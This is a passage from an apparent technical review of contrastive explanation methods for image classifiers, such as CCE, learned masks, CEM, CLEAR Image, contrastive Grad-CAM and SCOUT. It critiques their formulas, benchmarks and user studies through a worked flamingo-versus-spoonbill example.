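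Elliott and colleagues discuss two reasons why such small changes work. Tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the score, and some changes grow as they pass through the network's layers. Neither reason requires the changes to fall on the bird. According to *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), people perceive these changes as noise, so the altered images cannot serve directly as explanations.

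CCE avoids part of this objection because the user never sees the altered image. Wang and colleagues argue that changes in the network's features explain its decision better than changes in the pixels. Comparing features helps if the noise changes the same features that a real spoonbill would. If the noise changes the prediction in some other way, the maps will correctly show what it did but explain poorly why the network preferred flamingo. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) call CCE's results "theoretically unconvincing" in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* because the changes are imperceptible.

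### From feature changes to two maps

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each of which is a small grid showing how strongly the network detects one pattern at each location. For a class t, CCE multiplies each channel A(k) by a weight w(k) and adds the results:

R(t, x) = sum over channels k of w(k) × A(k)

The weight is the channel's average gradient for class t. CCE takes these weights from *Grad-CAM* (2016), but it keeps negative values in the grid instead of setting them to zero.

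For the original photograph, CCE averages this grid over five copies with a little random noise added. Let R̄(Q, x) be that average. The promoted and suppressed parts are

promoted = mean over the altered images of max(R(Q, x′) − R̄(Q, x), 0)

suppressed = mean over the altered images of max(R̄(Q, x) − R(Q, x′), 0)

The program scales each part separately to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The promoted part becomes the negative map, which should show what favours Q, and the suppressed part becomes the positive map, which should show what favours P. A location can appear on both maps if its value rises in some altered images and falls in others.

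Networks like ResNet50 apply only averaging and a linear step between the last convolutional layer and the logits. If the gradients are those of the logit, the values in R(Q, x) therefore add up to Q's logit, apart from a constant. Leaving aside the added noise, the promoted part minus the suppressed part would divide the change in Q's logit exactly among the locations, but the scaling removes this information.

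The next table continues the invented flamingo example, in which the spoonbill logit was 4. It assumes one altered image, no added noise and gradients of the logit.

| Region | Contribution to spoonbill logit before | After | Change | Negative map | Positive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neck | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bill | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 1 | 0 |
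| Water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deepest colour on the positive map marks a change of 0.1, in the body, while the deepest colour on the negative map marks a change of 2.0, in the bill. The neck was the main reason the model preferred flamingo, but it appears only on the map for spoonbill, because its evidence against spoonbill became weaker. Both maps use Q's features, so neither shows what supports the flamingo logit. A region that strongly supported flamingo and had no effect on spoonbill would be missing from both.

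Something similar may have happened in Wang and colleagues' examples. For "why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?", the negative map marks the head and the positive map marks the body. They describe the positive map as showing how similar the two birds' bodies are. For "why impala, rather than hartebeest?", the negative map marks the face and the positive map marks the horns, although they note that the two species have similar horns. As Lipton's argument about shared causes implies, a similar body or similar horns cannot explain why the model chose one class over the other. Wang and colleagues also reverse the method's definitions when they describe the impala maps, calling the negative map "suppressed" and the positive map "promoted".

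Wang and colleagues say that the suppressed part includes features that did not change, but their formula gives such features a value of zero. Unchanged features could still appear on the map for two reasons. First, the paper describes the score used to compute the gradients as a probability, and the gradient of a probability includes the factor p(Q) × (1 − p(Q)). If p(Q) rises from 0.12 to 0.98, this factor falls from about 0.11 to 0.02, which could shrink the weights everywhere and make an unchanged body look suppressed.

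The noise added to the original photograph could have a similar effect. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value, it moves each copy by a distance of about 19, almost ten times the limit for the altered images. Random noise affects a network much less than a deliberate change of the same size. But even if the altered image were identical to the original, the comparison would show some differences, and the scaling would amplify them to full strength.

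### A single map from the two parts

Insertion and deletion tests need one ranking of the pixels, so Wang and colleagues combine the two parts:

mixed map = 0.7 × suppressed + 0.3 × promoted

Here both parts come from the "why P?" version of the method, which lowers P's logit and compares P's own features. Suppose lowering the flamingo logit reduces the neck's contribution to it by 2.0 and the body's by 0.5, and raises the bill's by 0.1. After scaling, the suppressed part is 1 for the neck and 0.25 for the body, and the promoted part is 1 for the bill. Mixing the two parts gives 0.7 for the neck, 0.175 for the body and 0.3 for the bill.

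The bill now ranks above the body, although it changed only a fifth as much and in the opposite direction. All the values are positive, so the user cannot tell from the map that the bill differs in kind from the neck.

### Insertion and deletion results

Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 photographs from a collection compatible with ImageNet. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with their blurred versions in order of importance, 3.6 per cent at a time. In the insertion test, they started with the blurred image and restored the pixels in the same order. The score for each test was the area under the class probability curve. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, with a higher difference indicating a better map.

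| Method | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| CCE, mixed map | 40.06 | 40.99 |
| CCE, positive map only | 39.33 | 40.07 |
| CALM | 39.95 | 39.91 |
| I-GOS | 39.71 | 40.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.56 | 30.21 |

The mixed map scores best on both networks, but it beats the best competing method by only 0.11 on ResNet50 and 0.28 on VGG19, and the paper gives no margins of error. The positive map alone, which is closer to what a user would see, scores worse than CALM on ResNet50 and worse than I-GOS on VGG19.

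These tests also address only the question "why P?", because they track the probability of one class. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that insertion and deletion do not measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. Wang and colleagues support their maps for P and Q mainly with a handful of example photographs, and they ran no numerical test of whether the maps mark the regions that affect the margin.

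The paper's appendix shows how much the result depends on the weights in the mix. The difference score is 37.42 for the suppressed part alone, rises to 40.04 when that part has a weight of 0.7, and falls to 28.79 at a weight of 0.1. At 0.6 it is 39.85, which would have put CCE behind CALM on ResNet50. Wang and colleagues chose the weight by its score on the same kind of test, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so part of CCE's small lead may come from this tuning.

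Adding the promoted part helps, which is odd because that part is supposed to show what counts against P. This may be because it also falls mostly on the object, and restoring any part of the object tends to raise the class probability. The *Appendix* also reports that 61.1 per cent of the mapped importance fell on the target object in photographs from COCO, compared with 59.9 per cent for the next-best method.

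Some of the supplementary figures are hard to rely on. The *Appendix* labels the test of the weights as VGG19, but the scores at 0.7 match the paper's results for ResNet50 almost exactly. It also gives a score of 37.42 for the suppressed part alone, while the paper gives 39.33 for the positive map, which should be the same. Every row in the table for different distance limits is identical to a row in the table for different values of γ. If the distance table were correct, a limit of 4.0 would be better than the 2.0 that Wang and colleagues used.

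Using five altered images instead of one raises the score from 39.45 to 39.71 but triples the running time. Anyone who needs faster maps could probably use a single altered image and lose very little on this test.

Zhang and colleagues later compared CCE with their own method on photographs of birds and dogs. CCE came second in several tests, but the comparison does not look like independent evidence. For ResNet50 on the birds, eight of the ten insertion scores for methods in both papers are exactly 20 points lower than Wang and colleagues' ImageNet scores, and six of the ten deletion scores are identical to theirs. New measurements on different photographs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

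### The class deviation score

Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of their own, the class deviation score:

score = [z(P) for x − z(P) for x′] / (1 + average divergence of the non-target outputs)

The divergence measures how much the outputs for the other classes change between x and x′. A method scores well if it lowers P's logit substantially without changing those outputs much. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, CCE scored 5.96. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the most influential mask, scored 4.43, and Elliott and colleagues' method scored 0.74. CCE also scored highest on two other collections of photographs and on VGG19.

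CCE's objective for "why P?" minimises P's squared logit and penalises changes in the other logits, so the score measures almost exactly what the method optimises. A high score shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the saliency maps are accurate, because the formula uses only the original and altered images. Random noise scored 1.14, higher than Elliott and colleagues' method, even though their method is designed to change the prediction and noise is not.

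Elisha and colleagues object that the deviation score considers only the target class and ignores the effect on any particular alternative. When they applied it to five saliency methods on two convolutional networks, all the scores fell between 5.5 and 6.3, while scores on the deletion test ranged from about 11 to 20. Both measures ranked the methods in the same order, so for these methods the deviation score seems to have added little to the existing deletion test.

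### Parameter randomisation and running time

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the parameters of VGG19 with random values, starting from the last layer, and drew new maps at each stage. The maps changed dramatically, so CCE probably does not simply trace the outlines in the photograph, but this does not show that the original maps were right. Randomising the parameters changes the altered images as well as the features, and either could have changed the maps.

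CCE took 4.17 seconds per photograph on average, compared with 7.21 for Elliott and colleagues' method, 39.45 for RISE, and 0.93 for the contrastive version of Grad-CAM by Prabhushankar and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report a much smaller advantage over RISE, with CCE taking 13.5 seconds and RISE 16.9.

These times are for one explanation. CCE has to make new altered images for every alternative class, while RISE can reuse its runs for all of them. If each contrast takes CCE as long as a single explanation, RISE would be faster overall from about the tenth alternative by Wang and colleagues' timings, and from the second by Zhang and colleagues'.

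### The user study

For the user study, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 engineering students at their university. Each participant answered ten sets of questions about ImageNet photographs. They first guessed which classes the model might choose. Then they saw the model's result with maps from CCE, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, and rated on a five-point scale how well the maps convinced them of the result.

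The average rating was 4.34 for CCE, 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93 for I-GOS. At the end, 92 per cent of participants said the contrastive explanation had improved their confidence in the model. Wang and colleagues report that CCE's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant, but they used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes that separate groups gave the ratings. The same people rated all three methods, so a test for paired ratings would have been more appropriate. The preference for CCE may well be real, but the reported significance does not reliably show how strong it is.

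The study measured confidence, and people can be confident in a map that misrepresents the model. The participants guessed the model's classes before they saw any maps, so their guesses don't measure whether the maps helped them understand it. They also didn't have to say which features made the model prefer P to Q, or predict how it would classify a changed photograph. Xie and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding by asking people to match each map to its class.

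## Searching for the smallest change that favours the alternative class

CCE changes the whole photograph by an amount too small to see. A learned mask is more restricted, because the program can only hide parts of the photograph and is penalised for hiding more than necessary. The mask is already a map, since it shows which parts the program hid.

### Learned masks

In occlusion and RISE, a fixed pattern or a random generator decides which parts to hide. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used gradient descent to decide instead. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (fully visible), and hiding usually means blurring. To explain a class, the program looks for the mask that minimises

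λ × sum over pixels of (1 − m) + probability of the class for the masked image

The first term grows with the hidden area, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The solution is a small region that, when blurred, stops the network from recognising the class. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In their preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep the class probability high.

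The search takes 300 steps, far fewer than the thousands of runs RISE needs. But it requires access to the network's gradients and has to be repeated for each class.

With only these two terms, the program often found masks that exploited quirks of the network. In one photograph, it drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of hiding the pole it was supposed to remove. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it, penalised differences between neighbouring values, and shifted the image by a few random pixels during the search so that the mask could not depend on exact positions.

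The result still depends on λ. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) avoids this by fixing the mask's area. For each area, the method finds the smooth mask that gives the highest score, then chooses the smallest area that reaches a required score. Applied to spoonbill, it would find the smallest part of the photograph that reaches a given spoonbill score.

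A deletion mask shows only what supports a class. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, blurring a box around a truck's rear bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. A search for changes that lower the probability would never mark the bumper. Finding such regions for an alternative class requires searching for changes that raise its probability.

### Blurring what counts against Q

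Kang, Jung and Lee (2019), in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, look for the pixels whose blurring raises the probability of a chosen class. In one photograph, blurring a man's moustache made the network more confident in "abaya", a full-length garment worn by Muslim women. Their basic objective is to maximise

probability of Q for the masked image − penalty for hidden area − penalty for roughness

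When Kang and colleagues ran this search several times on the same photograph, they got a different mask each time. They suspect the softmax is the cause. Q's probability can rise either when Q's own logit rises or when the logits of other classes fall, so several quite different masks can do about equally well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they do not say which part of their procedure varied between runs.

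To separate the two routes, they add one of two penalties, each with a weight of 0.3:

- Factors for the target class: 0.3 × the size of the average change in the logits of all classes other than Q. This is meant to find pixels that hinder Q itself.
- Factors for non-target classes: 0.3 × the size of the change in Q's logit. This is meant to find pixels that support other classes.

In the second version, Kang and colleagues write the objective as minimising the summed probabilities of all the other classes. That sum is one minus Q's probability, so the goal is the same as in the first version and only the penalty differs.

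The three-region example shows what the penalties do. The logits for P, Q and R start at 3, 2 and 0. Hiding region a lowers P's logit by 2 and Q's by 1, while hiding b lowers P's by 1 and raises Q's by 0.5. The table leaves out the penalty on hidden area. Its last column adds 997 classes whose logits never change and are too low to affect the probabilities.

| Hidden regions | Gain in Q's probability | Non-target penalty | Target penalty, 3 classes | Target penalty, 1,000 classes |
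|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| b | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| a and b | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.0009 |

Without a penalty, hiding both regions is the best choice, even though region a supports Q. With three classes, the target penalty makes hiding region b alone the best choice, with a net gain of 0.18. This is correct because only region b lowers Q's logit. With the non-target penalty, hiding both regions is still the best choice, which is also correct because both support P.

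With 1,000 classes, however, the target penalty almost disappears because it applies to the average change over 999 logits, which a large fall in P's logit hardly affects. The best choice is again to hide both a and b, so the map no longer shows only what hinders Q. Kang and colleagues used networks with 1,000 classes, so their target maps may include a good deal of evidence for P. Maximising Q's logit directly would be a simpler way to find what hinders Q.

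In Kang and colleagues' best-known example, the network VGG-19 classified a photograph as "tusker" with a probability of 72.1 per cent. They chose "African elephant" as the alternative class Q and used the target penalty. The program blurred the end of the tusk, and the network then gave "African elephant" a probability of 72.3 per cent. They conclude that the network uses tusk length to tell the two classes apart.

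The result is good evidence that the tip of the tusk affects the choice between the classes. But the probabilities do not show whether the blurring raised the elephant logit or lowered the tusker logit, as with the cockatoo map. A lower tusker logit seems at least as likely, because a long tusk is obvious evidence for "tusker".

In a larger test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Kang and colleagues measured how much of the remaining distance to a probability of 1 the blurring covered:

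relative gain = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

| Network | Penalty | Average relative gain | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Target | 48.7% | 3.73% |
| VGG-19 | Non-target | 49.0% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-18 | Target | 44.9% | 3.60% |
| ResNet-18 | Non-target | 44.7% | 3.98% |

These gains are for each photograph's highest-scoring class, so they do not show how well the method works for an alternative class. They are also percentages of the largest possible rise, to a score of 1, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 50 per cent, and so does a rise from 0.998 to 0.999. The share of pixels includes only those with mask values above 0.6, so the program may have slightly blurred other pixels too.

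### Features missing from the image

A mask can hide the moustache or the end of the tusk because they are in the photograph. It cannot show that something is missing. With a fixed replacement value, each pixel of the masked image is

m × original value + (1 − m) × replacement value

If the original and replacement values are equal, the result is the same for every m. For example, in an image of a white handwritten 3 on a black background, the space where an extra stroke would turn the 3 into a 5 is already black. Replacing it with black has no effect on any class's score, even though its emptiness may be the reason the network did not predict 5. A grey replacement might have an effect, but it would show how the network responds to a grey patch, not to the missing stroke.

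*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which searches for additions (pertinent negatives) as well as parts already in the input (pertinent positives). The terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum, the pertinent negatives, points to flu.

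Let x be the image and δ the pattern that the program is looking for. For a pertinent negative, δ may only add to the image, and the program minimises

α × max[score of P − highest other score, −κ] + β × sum of |δ| + sum of δ² + η × reconstruction error of x + δ

The scores are for x + δ. The first term falls as another class's score approaches and then passes P's, and it stops falling once that score is κ higher than P's. The next two terms keep δ small, and the sum of absolute values also leaves most pixels unchanged.

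The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. One trained on handwritten digits rebuilds normal digits well and strange patterns badly. The squared difference between the image and its reconstruction therefore penalises additions that do not look like part of a digit.

For a pertinent positive, δ may contain only parts of the original image, and the network sees δ alone. The program minimises

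α × max[highest other score − score of P, −κ] + β × sum of |δ| + sum of δ² + η × reconstruction error of δ

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on a digit classifier that was 99.4 per cent accurate. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have changed the prediction to 5. For a 4, it was a line that closed the top to make a 9. This line was much clearer when CEM used the autoencoder.

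A pertinent negative differs from a region with a negative effect. The absence of the line supports predicting 3, whereas a stray stroke that lowers the score for 3 is evidence against it.

CEM also does not let the user choose Q. The first term compares P with whichever other class scores highest, so the search moves towards the class that is easiest to reach. In a test on invoices, an invoice rated medium risk could have moved towards low or high risk, and the search moved it towards high because that required a smaller change. Replacing the highest other score with Q's score would let the user choose Q, but the program would then have to check that no third class had overtaken both.

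In all three of Dhurandhar and colleagues' datasets, adding the pertinent negative changed the prediction every time. This is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, because the program selects its final answer from the additions that succeed. Experts asked about 45 invoices found the pertinent negatives suitable 94.7 per cent of the time. This suggests that the explanations made sense to people who knew the subject, but the experts could not tell whether the network's predictions depended on the same reasons.

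CEM suits digits because black clearly means nothing is there. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty, but they report no test on photographs. A flamingo also has a bill where the spoonbill's would go, so the program would need to replace part of the image as well as add to it.

### Replacing regions with content from Q

The new content can come from a real image of Q, as Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 method as a greedy, exhaustive search in the classifier's feature space. The method replaces key regions of the original image, one after another, with regions from the image of Q. If the features form a 7 by 7 grid and any cell from the image of Q can replace any cell in the original, the first step compares 2,401 swaps.

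Swapping in real content solves the problem of the missing bill, and the user can look at the region it came from. But the answer depends on which photograph of Q supplies the content. A greedy search can also miss changes that only work together. If a network can recognise a bird from either wing, replacing just one has no effect, so nothing favours that replacement as a first step. Chowdhury and colleagues say that methods of this type often fail to find an answer and produce images that are hard to interpret.

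CLEAR Image, a method from White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, uses generated content instead, partly to avoid the problems with black and blurred patches. White and colleagues mainly studied chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled as showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The alternative class was "healthy". The method has five steps:

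1. A generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make realistic images, produces a healthy version of the X-ray.
2. The program divides the X-ray into segments, guided by the differences between the two versions.
3. It replaces every combination of one to four segments with the matching segments from the healthy version and runs the classifier on each result.
4. It records the combinations that change the prediction and from which no segment can be left out.
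5. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the segments that are still original. The coefficients become the values on the map.

The program also checks the regression against the classifier. For one X-ray, changing the prediction to "healthy" required replacing four segments. The regression predicted that the probability of effusion would fall to 0.08, and the classifier gave 0.09.

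On the same X-ray, either of two segments was enough on its own to raise the probability of effusion above 0.99 when inserted into the healthy version. White and colleagues call this causal overdetermination and found it in 17 per cent of the X-rays. Occlusion would miss both segments, just as it misses both wings when either is enough. Many X-rays required several replacements:

| Segments replaced to change the prediction | Share of X-rays |
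|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 24% |
| More than 4, or no change found | 5% |

White and colleagues compared CLEAR Image's maps with those from Grad-CAM, LIME and extremal perturbation. They used a pointing game of their own design, which checks a map's squares from highest to lowest value and counts hits and misses until it has found every target. CLEAR Image scored on average 27 per cent higher than the other methods on 95 X-rays and 31 per cent higher on 100 artificial images.

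The targets on the X-rays were areas that a hospital doctor had marked as diseased, so this test measures agreement with the doctor more than with the classifier. The GAN changed pixels all over the X-ray, but White and colleagues kept only the changes inside the lungs. This also gave CLEAR Image an advantage, because the other methods could still mark areas outside the lungs. The comparison between predicted and actual probabilities is better evidence that the explanations describe the classifier.

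Choosing the alternative class, Q, is also easy for X-rays with two possible labels, because only one other label exists. To explain why a classifier chose flamingo rather than spoonbill, a researcher would need a GAN that can turn flamingos into spoonbills. White and colleagues acknowledge that training a GAN can be difficult.

### Minimal sets with a guarantee

The searches so far may stop at a good answer without finding the smallest one. Formal explanation methods define "smallest" exactly and try to prove that an answer meets the definition. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, take two definitions from earlier work:

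- A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction if their values change and everything else stays the same.
- An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction if their values stay the same, whatever happens to the others.

In both cases, the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would work. A different set that works may still have fewer features.

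In the two-wing example, if either wing is enough for recognition, the only contrastive explanation is the pair of wings, while each wing alone is an abductive explanation. If the network needs both wings, each wing alone is a contrastive explanation and the pair is the only abductive one. The two networks therefore have different sets of explanations, whereas centred RISE values and Shapley values cannot distinguish them.

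"Contrastive" here means that the prediction changes to any other class. To answer "why P rather than Q?", the definition would have to require the new prediction to be Q.

These methods usually rely on constraint solvers, which are too slow for large image classifiers. Minimal sets of pixels may also mean little to a user. Canizales and colleagues therefore use concepts, such as "forest" or "harbour", instead of pixels. They find a direction for each concept in CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and translate between this space and the classifier's features. They then erase sets of concepts from an image's features and check whether the prediction changes. For one image of a deer, they had to erase "rack" and "industrial" together to change the prediction.

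With 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to check, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. A single run is then enough to check whether a set of concepts works. They report evidence for this, but the assumption is a problem for contrastive questions because it excludes concepts that favour the alternative class Q strongly enough to change the outcome.

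Suppose the invented flamingo's neck has an effect of +2.1 on the margin instead of +2.0, and the bill's effect is still −1.2. The full margin is 2, so erasing both leaves flamingo ahead by 1.1. Restoring the bill puts spoonbill ahead by 0.1, which breaks the assumption. The bill is also the feature a user asking about spoonbill would most want to see.

A single image can have many minimal sets. For correctly classified cars and one method of erasing concepts, Canizales and colleagues' three search algorithms found an average of 3.5, 8.0 and 1,601.7 contrastive explanations per image. The researchers therefore count how often each explanation appears across many images. For a single photograph, choosing one minimal set to show would be fairly arbitrary, and the result is a list of words rather than a map.

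### Informative and adversarial changes

The objection to CCE's imperceptible changes applies to these searches too, because the smallest change that makes a network predict Q is often adversarial. Changing only a minimal set of pixels does not prevent this, because the formal definition allows those pixels to take any values, including ones that no camera would record.

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed how easily this happens with learned masks. For each photograph, they chose a class with no visible evidence in the image, usually the one the network considered least likely. Starting from a plain grey image, the program revealed parts of the photograph to raise the probability of that class. It could set a separate mask value for each colour of each pixel, with no penalty for the mask's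 size or roughness.

The program succeeded for all 1,000 photographs on each of four networks. In one example, it made a network classify a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a "limousine" with a probability of 1. It only faded the photograph's colours towards grey by different amounts, so restricting a program to hiding existing content does not prevent adversarial changes.

Wagner and colleagues then added a safeguard that lets a unit inside the network respond to the masked image only where it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. The success rate fell to 0.2 per cent on VGG16 and to zero on the other three networks. The safeguard works well for finding evidence already in the photograph, but it also rules out a real spoon-shaped bill, because that would activate units that the flamingo's bill did not.

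A coarse mask gives the program much less freedom. Kang and colleagues' mask has 784 values, whereas a mask with a separate value for each colour of each pixel in a 224 by 224 image has 150,528. Their masks are probably less adversarial than Wagner and colleagues' unrestricted ones, but they did not test this, which would be easy to do by choosing a Q with no visible evidence.

Generated images can have the same problem. Chowdhury and colleagues start from the classifier's final features, where the boundary between two classes is flat. If u is the list of features, w is the difference between the weights for P and Q, and |w| is its length, the closest point on the boundary is

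u − (margin / |w|²) × w

They move slightly past this point to make the network prefer Q, and train a generator to turn the new features into an image. When they rewarded the generator for keeping the pixels close to the original photograph, it began to add invisible noise that changed the prediction, which they had wanted to avoid. They replaced this reward with one that compares distances between images with distances between their features.

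Fong and Vedaldi accept that adversarial changes explain part of the network's behaviour, but they want to explain how it behaves on normal images. For a user who asks "why not spoonbill?", a change is informative if it is visible, looks like a step towards a spoonbill and does not depend on the exact pixel values. Fong and Vedaldi tested the last condition for the predicted class. They simplified the masks for 5,000 photographs and applied them with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probability fell quickly with all three, so the masked regions mattered regardless of how they were hidden. The same test would work for masks that are supposed to raise Q.

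Autoencoders and GANs make visible changes more likely, but they also add information about what a 5 or a healthy lung looks like. The new image may therefore differ from the original in ways that don't affect the classifier. CLEAR Image can detect these differences because it tests the segments separately. In one X-ray, the generated version differed from the original in four places, two of which were irrelevant to the classifier.

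## Gradient-based contrastive maps

The searches in the previous section use gradients to change an image step by step. Gradient-based maps leave the image unchanged and use only the derivatives at the original image, so they are much faster.

### Grad-CAM for any class

Most contrastive gradient methods build on Grad-CAM, which has four steps:

1. Run the network once and keep the output of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. This output consists of the channels A(k) that CCE also uses.
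2. Choose a class t and pass the derivative of its logit back to that layer. The weight w(k, t) is the average of channel k's derivatives over all locations.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

As a formula, the third step is

map for t = max(sum over channels k of w(k, t) × A(k), 0)

The class t can be any class. A map for spoonbill needs one more backward pass, with spoonbill's logit in place of flamingo's. Only the channel weights change, so if two classes rely on many of the same channels, their maps will look alike.

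Suppose each region of the invented flamingo from the first section activates its own channel and has the same effects on the logits as it did there. Before step 3 removes the negatives, the values for the body, neck and bill are then 3.0, 1.5 and −0.2 for flamingo, and 3.0, −0.5 and 1.0 for spoonbill. The body is the strongest region on both maps.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, explain that removing negative values restricts the map to features that support the class. A contrastive map needs those values, so the simplest contrastive version of Grad-CAM keeps them and backpropagates the margin instead of a single logit. This gives the signed flamingo map minus the signed spoonbill map in one backward pass.

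### Subtracting a second signal

Excitation backpropagation sends a signal of strength 1 down from the output unit for a class. Each unit divides its signal among the units below it, using only positive weights:

share of unit i's signal passed to unit j = a(j) × w(j, i) / sum over units m of a(m) × w(m, i)

Here a(j) is the activation of unit j and w(j, i) is the weight of its connection to unit i. The contrastive version adds a dual unit with the same weights as the class unit but the opposite signs:

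contrastive map = map from the class unit − map from the dual unit

As Li, Bai and colleagues explain, if the class unit detects elephants, the dual unit detects "non-elephants". The map therefore contrasts P with its absence rather than with a particular Q, so a user who asks "why flamingo rather than spoonbill?" gets the same map as one who asks "why flamingo rather than heron?"

Starting both signals at 1 also hides differences in strength. In the example, the flamingo unit would pass two thirds of its signal to the body and one third to the neck. The dual unit would pass its whole signal to the bill, the only region that counts against flamingo. The bill would then get −1, the largest value in magnitude on the map at that layer, even though its effect is only −0.2.

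Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) normally starts with the logit and divides it among the units below in proportion to their contributions, including negative ones:

relevance of j = sum over units i above of relevance of i × a(j) × w(j, i) / sum over units m of a(m) × w(m, i)

The contrastive version by Gu, Yang and Tresp uses mean contrast, subtracting relevance for other classes from relevance for the target. Wang and Wang also describe a later version by Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), which starts the propagation with the derivatives of the target's softmax probability instead of the target's logit. These derivatives are p(t) × (1 − p(t)) for the target and −p(t) × p(s) for every other class s.

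Wang and Wang consider this starting point insufficiently justified, and it could give misleading results in the flamingo example. The starting values are about +0.11 for flamingo and −0.10 for spoonbill. The body supplies half of the flamingo logit of 6 and three quarters of the spoonbill logit of 4, so it adds 3 to each and has no effect on the margin. Yet it gets a score of about 0.055 − 0.075 = −0.02, which counts against flamingo. Multiplying each starting value by the class's logit would correct this and give weighted contrast.

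### Passing back a loss between P and Q

Prabhushankar and colleagues start from the loss that would train the network to predict Q for this image. They pass its gradient back to the last convolutional layer and use the averages as Grad-CAM weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, J = −log p(Q), the gradient is

∇J = sum over all classes k of p(k) × ∇z(k) − ∇z(Q)

P matters in this formula only through its probability. If P has almost all of the probability, the gradient is close to ∇z(P) − ∇z(Q), the gradient of the margin. If P has probability 0.45, a third class 0.40 and Q 0.15, the map contrasts Q with a mixture of the other two. Apart from a constant factor, the map is the weighted contrast for Q with its sign reversed.

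Q can also be the same class as P, in which case the map shows what keeps the network from being more confident. For a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network classifies as "bull mastiff", the map highlights the cat.

Prabhushankar and colleagues give examples from several fields. The contrast between a convertible and a coupé highlights the car's roof, and the contrast between a bull mastiff and a boxer highlights the snout. These are sensible places to look, but the paper does not test whether these regions affect the network's scores.

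Prabhushankar and colleagues also apply the method to a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, where P and Q are two ratings. The network rated a compressed photograph of a lighthouse 0.58. The map for "why 0.58 rather than 0.75?" highlights the lighthouse, and the map for "why 0.58 rather than 1?" also highlights the cliff and parts of the sky. The researchers conclude that distortions in these extra areas keep the rating below 1.

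That conclusion is doubtful. The loss is (P − Q)², and its gradient is 2 × (P − Q) × ∇P. For a single rating, changing Q from 0.75 to 1 makes the gradient about 2.5 times as strong but doesn't change its pattern. Prabhushankar and colleagues did not rescale these maps, so the highlighting on the cliff and sky may just have become strong enough to see. However, the network rates the image in patches, and if each patch has its own loss, the pattern itself could change.

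### SCOUT

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply three maps instead of subtracting one from another:

map = a(P) × [max a(Q) − a(Q)] × a(s)

Each a is a map of gradient times activation in the last convolutional layer, and s is a score for the model's confidence. The product is large where the image supports P strongly, supports Q weakly and is easy to classify. Wang and Vasconcelos include the third factor because the maps for two similar classes usually cover most of the object, so the first two factors alone cannot isolate small details.

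They tried three confidence scores: the highest softmax probability, a measure of how unevenly the probability is spread over the classes, and the output of a separate network trained to predict how hard an image is. The last worked best. The first adds no new information because the highest probability is P's own, which makes a(s) identical to a(P), so the formula squares the map for P.

The second factor may not add much either. Wang and Vasconcelos define a(P) and a(Q) for probabilities, and if P and Q share almost all of the probability, the two maps are nearly opposite. With the first confidence score, all three factors then come from essentially the same map, so SCOUT would rank the locations that support P much as an ordinary map of P's probability does. Using logits would make a(Q) more informative, but the location with the most support for Q would always get zero, even if it supported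 P far more than Q.

A map of the original photograph cannot show a feature that the photograph lacks. SCOUT partly solves this problem by also drawing a map on a real photograph of Q, with the two classes reversed. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it marks the throat and bill on both birds, so the user can see that the Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill.

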